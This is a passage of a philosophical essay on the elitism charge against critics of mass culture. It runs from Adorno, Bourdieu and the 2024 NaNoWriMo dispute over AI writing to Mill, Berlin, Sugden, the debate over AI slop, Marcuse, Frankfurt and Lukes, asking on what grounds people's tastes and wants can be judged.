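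Changing the name doesn't settle who made the culture, though. Witkin argues that the industry mostly processes existing culture. The Beatles wore leather jackets in Hamburg because working-class rockers did, and their manager then softened the look for a mass audience. Witkin thinks selling such styles may even spread new means of expression to people who would never otherwise have met them. He calls this conjecture, and it needs evidence about how people use what they buy. But if he is even partly right, an attack on the product is also an attack on something ordinary people invented, and Adorno is still open to the charge despite the change of name.

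Adorno claimed that the culture industry had damaged popular art as well as serious art. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* he writes that low art once had a rebellious streak, which it lost when firms merged it with high art. American film producers said their pictures had to suit the level of eleven-year-olds, and he thought that they, rather than the critics, despised the public.

Edward Shils, another American sociologist, questioned the critics' motives. In "Daydreams and Nightmares" (1957), his review of an anthology called *Mass Culture*, he portrayed many of them as disappointed radicals who had expected the working class to change the world and blamed the cinema when workers went there instead. He also accused them of inventing a better past to compare the present with. The charge of disappointment may well fit Adorno, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. The charge of inventing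 a past largely misses him, because he had refused to compare the new listeners with past audiences.

*American Establishment* (1959), one of several replies to Shils, appeared in *Partisan Review*. It granted that the most popular entertainment threatens serious art least, because the two have so little in common, but objected that Shils had no stake in the small community that keeps difficult work going. The concern about who will sustain that community is fair, but it gives a factory worker no reason to read difficult poetry.

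In *Masscult and Midcult* (1960), the critic Dwight Macdonald used the example of *Life* magazine, where an issue might carry nine pages of Renoirs and a picture of a roller-skating horse. Admirers like Shils saw this as popular education, but Macdonald thought it left the impression that Renoir and the horse were both talented. Somebody would have had to ask the readers to find out whether Shils or Macdonald was right.

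Hannah Arendt disputed Shils's claim that individuality had flowered in mass society. She credited the discovery of the modern individual to people like Rousseau, who rebelled against the "good society" of the upper classes. She thought the traits we now attribute to mass man first appeared in that society, so a critic of mass culture who follows her has no reason to look down on the poor for them.

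### Taste as a mark of rank

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu supported the elitism charge with survey evidence. For *Distinction* (1979), he asked people in France about the music, paintings and photographs they liked, and about their food, furniture and schooling. Taste closely followed education and family background. Teachers and artists tended to prefer Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers and shopkeepers tended to prefer the *Blue Danube* waltz. Bourdieu argued that a taste for difficult works is something like inherited money. In his view, people who acquire it at home seem naturally refined, and it separates them from people who never had the chance to acquire it.

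This describes Adorno well. Hurley, reviewing a book about Hobsbawm and jazz, reports the view that Adorno's dislike of jazz grew out of the habits of the *Bildungsbürger*, the educated German middle class. The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds argues more generally, in Bourdieu's spirit, that people sort works into high and low to show who they are, and that this explains the sorting much better than real differences in quality do.

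The usual reply is that the social origin of a judgement doesn't make it false, which is true. The belief that smoking causes cancer may also vary with education and is still true, but we have evidence for it that doesn't depend on anyone's upbringing. If a critic can point to nothing except his trained dislike, learning where the dislike came from should make us trust it less.

Adorno is in a poor position to resist this, because he discounted listeners' enjoyment on the same grounds. If conservatoire training makes students dislike hit songs, good and bad alike, their dislike isn't evidence about any particular song either. It would be special pleading to discount a shop assistant's taste because radio shaped it, but trust Adorno's despite his training in Vienna.

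Both sides can avoid the problem by giving reasons that someone with a different upbringing can check. Adorno did this for Beethoven but not for the hit songs, and several of the checkable reasons he gave about jazz were wrong. Those mistakes don't affect his account of promotion, but they considerably weaken his claim that the differences fans heard were superficial, because that claim depends on how well he listened. Knowledgeable people who checked his account of jazz found that he had missed differences that mattered, so we should expect that he missed some in the hit songs too.

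Adorno did not, however, speak for concertgoers. His essay on Bach in *Prisms* attacks Bach's admirers, who, he says, enjoy the order in the music because it lets them submit to something. He says they have turned Bach into a composer for organ festivals in well-preserved Baroque towns. Such people would probably have named the *Well-Tempered Clavier* in Bourdieu's survey, so the essay is evidence against the idea that Adorno was defending the taste of his class. It doesn't clear him of elitism, because he also claimed to hear Bach better than they did, and he trusted the hearing of a group much smaller than the educated middle class.

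Adorno had also made the charge sharply himself. In "Cultural Criticism and Society", the opening essay of *Prisms*, he writes that the cultural critic can hardly avoid seeming to have "the culture which culture lacks". Professional critics, he says, began as reporters who guided buyers around the market in books and art, and their authority came with the job whether or not they knew anything. He was especially hard on critics who deplore materialism, since they blame people for wanting goods when so many have to go without them. This is a good account of critics' vanity, though Adorno shared that vanity himself.

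### The charge and the critics of AI

In 2024 the charge came up in a dispute about writing with AI. National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), a nonprofit that challenged people to write 50,000 words every November, posted a statement that "the categorical condemnation of Artificial Intelligence has classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’* reports.

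They gave three reasons, which the science-fiction news site File 770 reprints. Some writers can't afford to pay a person for feedback. Some need help to finish because they have disabilities, less schooling or a weaker command of the language. Publishers are also less likely to offer contracts to writers from underrepresented minorities, who may then have to pay to publish their own work.

Three members of the organization's writers' board resigned: Daniel José Older, Cass Morris and Rebecca Kim Wells. After the first protests, the organizers added a paragraph conceding that some people in AI were harming writers. They also softened the main sentence to say that wholesale condemnation of AI "ignored" issues of class and disability. File 770 noted that the event's new sponsor, the editing software ProWritingAid, had recently added AI features.

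The argument about money has some force. If a critic says that real writers manage without help, it is fair to ask who paid for his editor. But many opponents of AI had a different objection. 404 Media mentions that Jonathan Franzen, George R. R. Martin and other novelists had sued OpenAI for allegedly copying their work without permission. Their complaint would be the same if every ChatGPT user were rich and healthy, so calling it classist doesn't answer it.

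Disabled writers were among those who objected, and they replied that it was ableist to suggest they needed a machine to write. In their view, the organizers had spoken for a group without listening to it, which is what people accuse elitist critics of doing. These writers don't speak for every disabled writer, since some do find the software useful. But a writer can need help from AI without wanting it to write the book. The organizers had drawn this more helpful distinction the year before, when they welcomed AI as an aid but said that having ChatGPT write the entire novel would defeat the purpose of the challenge.

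Some critics no longer apologize for snobbery. MediaCat's *Why we can't 'just let people enjoy things'* (2025), by its editor James Swift, describes two newspaper essays from that year. In the *Guardian*, Rachel Aroesti felt it was churlish to shame people for seeking mindless entertainment in hard times, but wondered whether such entertainment had helped cause them. In *The Times*, James Marriott argued that social media had given a platform to existing intolerance. He asked whether liberal democracy might need an elite to impose unnatural ideas such as respect for one's enemies, though Swift stresses that Marriott didn't fully endorse this.

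Aroesti worries about consequences, so her argument doesn't depend on anyone sharing her taste, but it needs evidence that bad entertainment makes people or politics worse, which Adorno lacked. Marriott worries mainly about who gets heard. As Swift acknowledges, policing taste is different from giving everyone an equal voice. Someone could think most popular television is rubbish and still want everybody who watches it to vote, post and publish.

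Swift links the new mood to generative AI. Technology companies can increasingly make content on the spot and use algorithms to show it to people. He isn't sure that audiences will reject AI slop on their own. The term is a disparaging name for cheap, mass-produced AI content that looks competent but lacks substance. He understands why creators and media owners are warming to the idea that some content is better than the rest, since their living may depend on it. This financial interest doesn't prove them wrong, but a novelist who calls machine-written novels empty should expect readers to ask for specific passages that support her claim.

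## The case for letting people's own choices decide

Suppose the novelist finds those passages and convinces every reader that machine-written novels are empty. Some readers may keep buying them anyway. Many liberal thinkers would let them, even if they shared her opinion of the novels, because their arguments for letting adults choose what to read don't depend on adults choosing well.

### Mill on who knows best

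The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may compel an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not ..." Mill applied the principle to public opinion as well as the law, and thought social pressure could be harder to escape than many kinds of political oppression.

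Mill argues that each person cares more about his own life than anyone else does, and that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. An outsider has only general rules, which may be false, and which he may misapply even if they are true. Even if people who play AI songs for hours were usually lonely, an official wouldn't know that a particular listener drives a lorry at night and plays them to stay awake.

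This argument is stronger for immediate effects than for long-term ones. A listener knows better than anyone whether a song cheers her up. She has no such advantage in judging what ten years of these songs will do to her patience with longer pieces, because she can't compare herself with the person she would otherwise have become. Adorno's political charge, that years of such listening make people less able to judge and resist, is about long-term effects, though Mill could reply that the critic doesn't know what those are either.

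Mill also argued that people interfere badly, and he considered this his best argument. A majority is often right about duties to others, because it is judging its own interests, but when it makes rules about private conduct it is judging what is good for other people, or merely following its own preferences. The Puritans tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were strong enough, and Mill thought that people with similar views might yet win a majority in Parliament. He held that a person's taste is "his own peculiar concern", like his opinions or his purse.

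Mill could hold this view without thinking that all tastes are equal. He thought that some people had low or depraved taste, and that others could rightly feel distaste or, in extreme cases, contempt for them. He wished people would tell each other such things more often than politeness allowed. He would have let Adorno publish all his criticism of popular music, but not stop anyone from listening to it.

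Mill treats a person's voluntary choice as some evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". Adorno's account of promotion does little to weaken this modest claim, because a listener whom publishers have coaxed into liking a song can certainly endure it. Mill makes an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Because the man can't leave, his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him. By the same reasoning, each month that a subscriber could cancel but doesn't is fresh evidence that the subscription is at least endurable to her, though weak evidence if she has forgotten that she is paying.

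### Berlin and the "real self"

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that Mill had treated two separate claims as one: that coercion is bad in itself, although it may prevent something worse, and that truth and originality can flourish only where people are free. Berlin thought the historical evidence was against the second claim, since the strict Calvinists of Scotland and New England produced fiery individualists at least as often as more tolerant societies did. Anyone who defends listeners' free choice on the grounds that it will lead to better music therefore needs evidence for that, and it is safer to argue that the choice is theirs to make.

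Berlin distinguished two senses of freedom. A person is free in the negative sense to the extent that others leave her alone, and in the positive sense if she is her own master. He was more afraid of what rulers could do with the positive sense, and he described how it starts as an innocent idea and becomes a dangerous one.

Someone who wants to be her own master may notice that she is sometimes a slave to her passions. She then sees herself as divided into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that craves. A ruler may claim to know what the higher self wants. At first he might say only that she wouldn't resist him if she were as rational and well informed as he is. But he may go on to say that her "real" self already wants what he is forcing on her. He can then ignore her protests, and even torture her, in the name of her freedom.

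Berlin called this last step a "monstrous impersonation". It treats what a person would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses. He accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her and even widen her liberty, but he objected to pretending that she had chosen the coercion.

Critics like Adorno can mean different things when they talk about people's real interests. A critic who tells a listener that AI songs are bad for her, whatever she wants, is making an honest claim that he has to defend. If he tells her that deep down she wants Schoenberg, he is passing off his own judgment as her wish. He can fairly predict that she would prefer Schoenberg after a year of lessons, as long as he doesn't act as though she had already taken them and agreed with him.

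Berlin's lecture also partly supports the critics. He describes a view, which he traces to Kant, that shaping people against their will to one's own pattern denies what makes them human, and he includes "all thought control and conditioning" in this. Adorno accused the culture industry of much the same thing. People who quote Berlin against the critics should therefore be willing to ask whether the streaming company is conditioning its audience.

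Berlin also noted that negative liberty concerns how much a person is controlled, not who controls them. A liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects wide freedom without giving them any part in government. Similarly, AI systems might let every listener play whatever she liked while no human had much say over what new music existed. Her freedom to choose is a good reason not to restrict her for her own good, but it doesn't answer the influence claim, which concerns who governs the culture. Berlin thought that the wish to govern oneself may be as deep as the wish to be left alone.

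### Looking for the preference beneath the choice

A milder version of the real self appears in economics. Economists traditionally assumed that people have consistent preferences, and they judged policies by how well those preferences were satisfied. Experiments then showed that people's choices change with details that should not matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then named a price for selling it back, and their median price was $7.12.

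Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full information, complete attention, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control, and measure her welfare by that choice. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". The best-known examples come from Thaler and Sunstein, who want policymakers to steer people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves".

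The students may have overvalued the mug at $7.12 or undervalued it at $3.12, and the experiment doesn't show which. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect a correct answer have imagined a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. They find no evidence that such an agent exists.

They test the idea on Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. The cafeteria's director wants to give him what he truly prefers. So they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no rule of logic for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he makes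 no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, and Joe has no hidden preference for the director to find.

Some choices are mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a household picks the dearer tariff because the pricing is confusing, everyone can agree that it would rather have paid less. But suppose a listener plays AI ballads on the way to work and Bach on Sundays. There is no logical reason to treat the Sunday choice as the listener's true preference, and a critic who does so is probably relying on his own opinion of Bach.

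Their argument also challenges the idea of a reflective preference. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a version of purification in which we start from what a person currently cares about and work out where ideal, well-informed reasoning would lead them. Sugden replies in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that people's sense of what matters can be as changeable as their choice of snack. If he is right, the listener might endorse her playlist after thinking about it on Monday and disown it on Friday. This would be a good reason to ask her more than once, and if her answers kept agreeing, we would learn something that we couldn't learn from any single choice.

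Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that economists can purify preferences without assuming that people have a rational agent inside them. He appeals to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. His argument may meet the psychological objection, but it doesn't obviously tell us which attitude to change. A student would be consistent whether she valued the mug at $3 in both situations or at $7 in both.

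### Opportunity instead of correction

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised purification, proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without using preferences at all. His criterion in *The community of advantage* (Sugden, 2019), a summary of his book of the same name, is that more opportunity for a person is better than less, as that person sees it. This includes the opportunity to change her mind, so her preferences need not be consistent.

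He compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. You don't know whether at eighty you will want to take a cruise, help your children buy a house or leave everything to stray dogs. You can still see that a larger pension would be better than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can tell you so without holding any view on how you should use the money.

Sugden also thinks paternalists give their advice to the wrong person. Economists usually address an imaginary benevolent planner, who could act on their advice without asking anyone. Sugden wants them to address citizens, who have to agree that a proposal is in their own interests. If an economist thinks a woman is about to choose badly, the economist should tell her rather than "someone who has assumed the role of a self-appointed guardian".

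By this standard, a streaming service gives subscribers something when it labels AI music or lets them filter it out, and takes something away when it deletes the music for their own good. Sugden accepts some regulation, including rules against cartels, the abuse of monopoly power and needlessly complicated prices. He also accepts that most people would admit to not reading the small print in their insurance contracts, and might be glad if a regulator made companies display the important clauses. But he requires that the people concerned acknowledge the error. A rule against autoplay would therefore be justified only if listeners said that they let the music run for longer than they meant to.

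Sugden sees his position as a reply to the elitism of intellectuals who respect people's attitudes only if those attitudes meet a standard of rationality. Adorno's critics made a similar complaint about a different standard. One of Sugden's examples is an investment experiment in which the researchers took a participant's poor grasp of compound interest as a sign that her valuations were wrong whenever they depended on an interest rate. Cass Sunstein replies, in Sugden's paraphrase, that some errors are too obvious and too costly for anyone to wait for a definition of error. That reply is reasonable when applied to a confusing energy tariff, but it would be strange to apply it to someone's choice of song.

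Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, call Sugden's opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because they think people also value a sense of competence and autonomy. In their example, a hypermarket opens in a small German town. Residents may fear that shopping there will change what they want, but find that they can't resist the low prices. Sugden also considers what he calls "cultural contagion", in which the hypermarket changes its customers' preferences and the change then spreads to neighbours who never chose it. He concedes that his book doesn't address this possibility.

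That gap is serious for culture, because people pick up their tastes from each other and each person's choices affect what is available to others. Sugden accepts that everyone's opportunities in a market depend on other people's choices. If most of a town's residents stop going to concerts, the few who still want to go may lose the concert hall, even though nobody overruled their choice.

He also accepts that the residents might vote to protect their old shops and still buy their groceries at the hypermarket, and he doesn't consider either preference more authoritative. A listener could likewise stream AI songs every night and vote for a law that keeps human musicians in work. Her streaming alone wouldn't show what she wants for music in general, because her vote is also one of her choices.

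### Slop as an answer to demand

Someone can say that people should be free to watch AI slop without defending it, but some scholars think critics have judged it too quickly. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Slop Matters*, ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value, and answer that "people want more content than humans can supply."

On this view, each person would enjoy many things that nobody has made, because the audience for them is too small to cover the cost. AI reduces the cost to almost nothing, so it becomes worth making something for an audience of one. *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich 2026), a reply to this argument, quotes the example of a child who would love to see a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear but would usually have trouble getting him to do it.

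The video adds to the child's opportunities, but Nishal and colleagues point out that nobody has asked whether the father wants it to exist. This is an ordinary case for Mill's harm principle, because the video may harm someone other than the person who enjoys it.

Kommers and colleagues say that slop serves a social function. They compare themselves to an anthropologist, who can say that religion has a social function without recommending it. Their examples include employees who turn out pointless documents and dictators who turn out propaganda. Their point about demand helps explain why there is so much slop, but it doesn't show that any of it is good.

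Nishal and colleagues object that satisfying one child in private isn't a social function, unless the good of society is just the sum of individual satisfactions. They add that the video hardly counts as slop by Kommers and colleagues' own definition, which lists three typical features: superficial competence without substance or communicative intent, far less effort than the result would otherwise take, and suitability for mass production. The child has a joke in mind, which is a communicative intent. The objection about mass production is weaker, because Kommers and colleagues allow for personalised items that a system could produce in bulk.

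The objection about private satisfaction is fair, but a defender of the child's choice doesn't need to show that the video serves a social function. People don't have to justify singing in the shower by its benefit to society. If the father agreed to the video, Mill would see no reason to interfere, even if only one person enjoyed it. A government deciding whether to subsidise such videos would need to know more than whether someone enjoyed them.

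### Songs that critics came round to

Kommers and colleagues also argue from history. In 1939, the American critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, his name for low-quality commercial culture that borrows the tricks of serious art. They think his attack describes AI slop pretty well, but he singled out the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's commercial songwriting business, and the paintings of Norman Rockwell. People now call those songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. The songbook includes "Night and Day", whose fans Adorno thought enjoyed little more than recognizing it. Kommers and colleagues answer the claim that AI slop is different from all earlier popular culture by replying that Greenberg said the same of kitsch.

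This is a good reason to distrust confident contempt, but we can't tell from famous reversals how often critics are wrong. Suppose that critics in 1939 dismissed 1,000 songs and 50 of them later became standards. The critics would have made some embarrassing mistakes, but 95% of the songs they dismissed would have stayed forgotten, though a forgotten song may still have been good. Nishal and colleagues similarly say that the argument would work equally well for spam and clickbait.

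The rehabilitation of kitsch is also an odd argument for a defender of popular choice to use, because it counts against particular critics but still leaves critics to decide what has value. A museum and a respectful name are signs that educated opinion has changed. The people who bought "Night and Day" when it was new didn't need educated approval to like it, and they would have been just as entitled to their records if the song had never become respectable.

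Nishal and colleagues think that kitsch recovered its reputation under three conditions that slop may lack:

- Kitsch was in dialogue with recognisable artistic standards, while slop has no communicative intent.
- Kitsch gave people objects in common to talk about, while a personalised video may have one viewer.
- Audiences and critics engaged with kitsch over many years, while slop appears in huge quantities and takes almost no effort to make.

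They offer fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters, as a form that does meet the conditions. Its writers share genre conventions, give each other stories and comment on each other's work.

The condition about standards shows less than it seems to, because Nishal and colleagues derive the lack of intent from the definition of slop. If somebody used an AI generator to say something, and audiences came to admire the result, people would stop calling it slop. Slop could never be rehabilitated, but only because of how we use the word. The other two conditions are about what people do, so we can check them. Some AI images circulate widely enough for strangers to share jokes about them, such as Shrimp Jesus, which Kommers and colleagues mention. We don't know whether anyone will still care about these images in thirty years.

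Nishal and colleagues make a better argument when they claim that slop, unlike kitsch, makes other culture harder to produce. They cite research that slop damages the online spaces creative communities depend on, and say it can crowd out human work. If so, people who never watch slop also lose something. Mill and Sugden could both take this argument seriously without deciding whether slop is any good, because the argument is about other people's opportunities.

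### Who decides which demand is authentic

Nishal and colleagues also question whether the demand for slop deserves the respect that Kommers and colleagues give it. Technology companies design their platforms to keep people watching, which creates a need for constant consumption that slop helps to fill. Nishal and colleagues ask whether demand that companies manufacture for their own benefit should count as much as "authentic demand". Adorno made a similar point about hit songs and the people who plugged them.

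They never define authentic demand, but they write that demand "doesn't emerge naturally, it is created", and that communities form people's preferences. If all demand is created, that can't be what makes the demand for slop inauthentic. Demand for Beethoven is created too, often through piano lessons, and Bourdieu's work suggests that a taste children acquire at home only looks natural.

A critic could easily fill the gap with his own taste, calling a want authentic only when he thinks its object is worth wanting. He would then again be judging what people should enjoy, while appearing to talk only about technology companies. If he went on to say that viewers don't really want what they spend their evenings watching, Berlin's warning would apply to him as well.

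Mill suggests a way to avoid this. He considered whether the state should close public gambling houses while leaving people free to gamble at home. The argument for closing them was that people should choose, wisely or foolishly, without pressure from those who "stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own". He thought the argument was strong but wouldn't say whether it justified closing them, and he thought it gave even less reason to interfere with ordinary buying and selling. He did think that the interest dealers in strong drink had in promoting drunkenness justified some restrictions on them. But he opposed limiting the number of beerhouses to keep temptation away from workers, because that treated workers as children.

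On this approach, a regulator would look at what the seller does and wouldn't need an opinion about the product. The regulator could ask whether a platform hides the button that stops the next video, or whether people keep watching once the app no longer pushes videos at them. The same questions would apply to a service that streamed only Beethoven. This would still involve judgement, because every seller encourages demand and somebody has to decide which methods are unfair. But people who disagree about the value of the videos could agree that hiding the button is unfair. They would find it harder to agree on when a person's history makes a want less her own, which requires tests of how wants are formed.

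Nishal and colleagues propose interviews, focus groups and surveys to find out why people do or don't consume slop. Adorno, by contrast, dismissed listeners' answers in 1938 before hearing them. But researchers would have to decide beforehand which answers would persuade them that a viewer's demand was authentic. If a viewer said that she knew how the platform worked, had tried a month without it and had gone back because the videos made her laugh, it is hard to see what further evidence they could ask for.

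## The case for judging wants by how they were formed

People can question a want without looking down on the thing wanted. If a man drinks gin every night because he can't stop, his friends may worry about him and still think gin is a good drink. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a former colleague of Adorno and Horkheimer, questioned most of the wants of rich societies in a similar way, asking where they came from and whose interests they served.

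### True and false needs

Marcuse calls a need false if powerful social interests have imposed it on a person to repress him, and if it perpetuates "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". Satisfying such a need may feel very good, and Marcuse objects to that happiness only when it stops people from seeing that their society is sick and could be cured. He calls this condition "euphoria in unhappiness". He thinks most needs to relax, have fun and follow the advertisements are false, and that only the needs for food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

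This definition combines a want's origin with its effect, and one can be bad while the other is good. A toothpaste company may have only profit in mind when it teaches children to brush their teeth, but the habit still does them good. To call a need false, Marcuse would have to show both that somebody imposed it and that it keeps people oppressed, and he shows neither for a factory worker's wish to watch television after a shift.

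Marcuse expected critics to say that he overrated the power of the media. He answered that people have been conditioned long before they turn on the radio. But then conditioning can't distinguish false needs from true ones, which is the same difficulty Nishal and colleagues had with authentic demand. Marcuse even says that liberation would replace one system of conditioning with another. He can still judge needs by their effect, that is, by whether they serve the best development of everyone that the available resources allow. This standard is fairly clear when applied to hunger and pointless toil, but not when applied to songs.

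Marcuse says that individuals themselves must decide which needs are true, but "only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. He thinks that while others manipulate them, their answer isn't really theirs. He also says that no tribunal has the right to decide for them. This means nobody can decide yet, but Marcuse has already told his readers that most of their fun is a false need.

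The British philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attacked this position in The New York Review of Books in October 1969. He argued that if most people can't feel their true needs, a minority has to voice those needs for them, and that Marcuse counts himself in that minority. This is a little unfair to Marcuse, who in 1964 called any tribunal that decides people's needs for them reprehensible. But MacIntyre was also discussing later essays, in which he thought Marcuse was willing to let enlightened minorities suppress harmful opinions.

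In a short book on Marcuse the following year, MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to say what other people truly needed, and how he had escaped the conditioning that affected everyone else. *Herbert Marcuse* (1970), a review in the *Review of Metaphysics*, called the book "a stinging polemic", but its questions are good ones. MacIntyre also held that a rational person makes clear what evidence would count against his beliefs. Anyone who wants to do better than Marcuse therefore has to say who is entitled to judge a want, and what could prove the judge wrong.

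### Judges who know both pleasures

Mill had offered one answer a century earlier. In *On Liberty* he wanted society to leave people alone with their tastes, but in *Utilitarianism* he argued that some pleasures are better than others and left the comparison to people who know both. For Mill, a pleasure is more desirable if all or almost all of these people clearly prefer it, apart from any feeling that they ought to. It is higher in quality if they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent.

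On this view, a judge's authority comes from experience, which other people can acquire too. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) concludes that everyone should get enough education to enjoy the higher pleasures. Mill wants judges who are equally capable of enjoying both of the pleasures they compare. This excludes a listener who has heard only AI ballads from judging whether they are better than string quartets. It also excludes a critic who has never managed to enjoy an AI ballad, and it would probably have excluded Adorno as a judge of jazz.

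Mill acknowledges that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures drift away from them. Some, he says, give in to temptation, as people do when they ruin their health. Others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compares to "a very tender plant". Young people soon lose it if their work and company give them no chance to use it. They then turn to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get, or the only ones they can still enjoy.

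This claim about how wants are formed is plausible. Someone who has worked double shifts for ten years may well have lost the patience for long novels. But the claim also lets Mill dismiss anyone whose preferences count against his view. A conservatoire graduate who gives up Berg for AI ballads ought to be an excellent judge, yet Mill could say that she is weak-willed or that her capacity for higher pleasures has died. He doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". To keep the rule falsifiable, he would need a separate check on her capacity, such as whether she can still follow a long piece and tell a good performance from a poor one.

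The judges may also disagree, and Mill then treats the majority's verdict as final. If 70 of 100 people who know both AI ballads and string quartets well preferred the quartets, that would be useful guidance for a newcomer with time to try only one. But it wouldn't show that the other 30, who are just as experienced, are wrong about what they enjoy more.

### What a person wants to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that doesn't need a panel in a 1971 article, which course notes from Pomona College summarize. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what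 Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

He uses three drug addicts to show the difference this makes:

- The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him. When it does, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug.
- The "wanton" addict has cravings too, but never considers whether he wants them to move him.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, so his will isn't free, but Frankfurt says that he takes it freely.

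By this test, we have reason to question a want if the person wishes it didn't move her. A listener who deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, angry with herself both times, resembles the unwilling addict, while someone who uses it more but sees it as a harmless pleasure does not. The test relies on what she says on reflection and what she does to resist, so nobody has to decide whether the songs are good.

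Many people have no view about their background music, so the test gives no result for them. They aren't necessarily at fault for having no view. In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says we can approve or disapprove of what we notice ourselves feeling, but warns that dividing ourselves in this way makes it harder to be spontaneous. A listener who examined her motives before every song might not enjoy any of them.

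The harder problem is where the second-order desire came from. A woman who grew up among strict Puritans may love dancing and wish that she didn't. Her disapproval looks more like something other people gave her than her love of dancing does, but Frankfurt's test gives priority to the disapproval. The Pomona notes raise this kind of worry, along with the question of why we should stop at the second order. She might have a third-order wish to be rid of her disapproval, and a fourth-order view about that.

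Frankfurt changed his account to stop this regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness about them or resistance to them. This stops the regress, but it also lets a perfectly contented consumer pass his test, including one whom Marcuse would describe as euphoric in unhappiness. She would pass even if a company had shaped both her taste and her contentment with it, because she would feel no restlessness.

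Other philosophers look at how the person came to approve of her desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls these accounts "procedural" and names Gerald Dworkin, also known for his analysis of paternalism, among their defenders. A procedural account could discount the listener's approval if someone had manipulated her into it. But then someone has to investigate her history, and her own answer is no longer enough.

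### What people would want without domination

Raymond Geuss, an American philosopher, and Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, ask what people would want if others weren't dominating them. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Geuss analyzed the kind of theory that Adorno, Marcuse and their colleagues in the Frankfurt School were trying to build. According to Understanding Society's *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), such a theory criticises people's outlook for being a delusion, not for being nasty or immoral.

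The London Review of Books' *Ideal Speech* quotes Geuss as saying that critical theories aim at "enabling" people "to determine what their true interests are". A critic can therefore suggest to a listener that she has misunderstood her interests, but the listener has to be able to work that out for herself.

Geuss also says that Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and later member of the school, took a false outlook to be one that people could only have acquired "under conditions of coercion" (quoted in LibraryThing's *Raymond Geuss*). This standard doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is very hard to meet. A belief that slaves deserve their slavery might meet it. It is much harder to show that nobody could have come to love AI ballads without coercion, since somebody might simply hear one and like it.

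Lukes came to the question from the study of power. In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientist Robert Dahl and others looked for power by checking whose policy won in open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up. A researcher could detect this by finding people whose grievances never got a hearing. Bachrach and Baratz thought that if nobody had a grievance, we should presume that people agreed.

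In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes argues that this misses the most effective kind of power, which prevents grievances from arising. He asks whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to get others to have the desires you want them to have. He says this happens in quite ordinary ways, through schooling, the mass media and control of information, and notes that Dahl himself wrote that leaders shape people's preferences. If we assume that people who don't complain must agree, we rule out manipulated agreement by definition.

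This doesn't require anyone to be a passive dupe. In a later summary, Lukes (2012) writes that people subject to such power are usually active participants, and that the powerful may shape others' wants unintentionally. Nor does ignorance have to be the only thing holding people back. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, criticises the textbook theory of false consciousness, in which dominated people stay dominated because they misunderstand their own interests. On that theory, explaining their interests to them should help a great deal. The theory fits Adorno's listeners poorly, because they half know what the industry is doing to them and want its songs anyway.

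Lukes's own account risks being circular. By his definition, one person has power over another when he affects her in a way contrary to her interests. A piano teacher also shapes her pupils' wants, and most of us wouldn't call that domination, so to tell whether a streaming company dominates a listener, we need to know what her interests are. But we were hoping to discover her interests by asking what she would want if nobody dominated her.

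Lukes tries to avoid this circularity by arguing that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. One of his main examples is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not adopt them until 1962, although the company did little openly to prevent them. The comparison gives some idea of what people in Gary might have demanded if the company had been less powerful.

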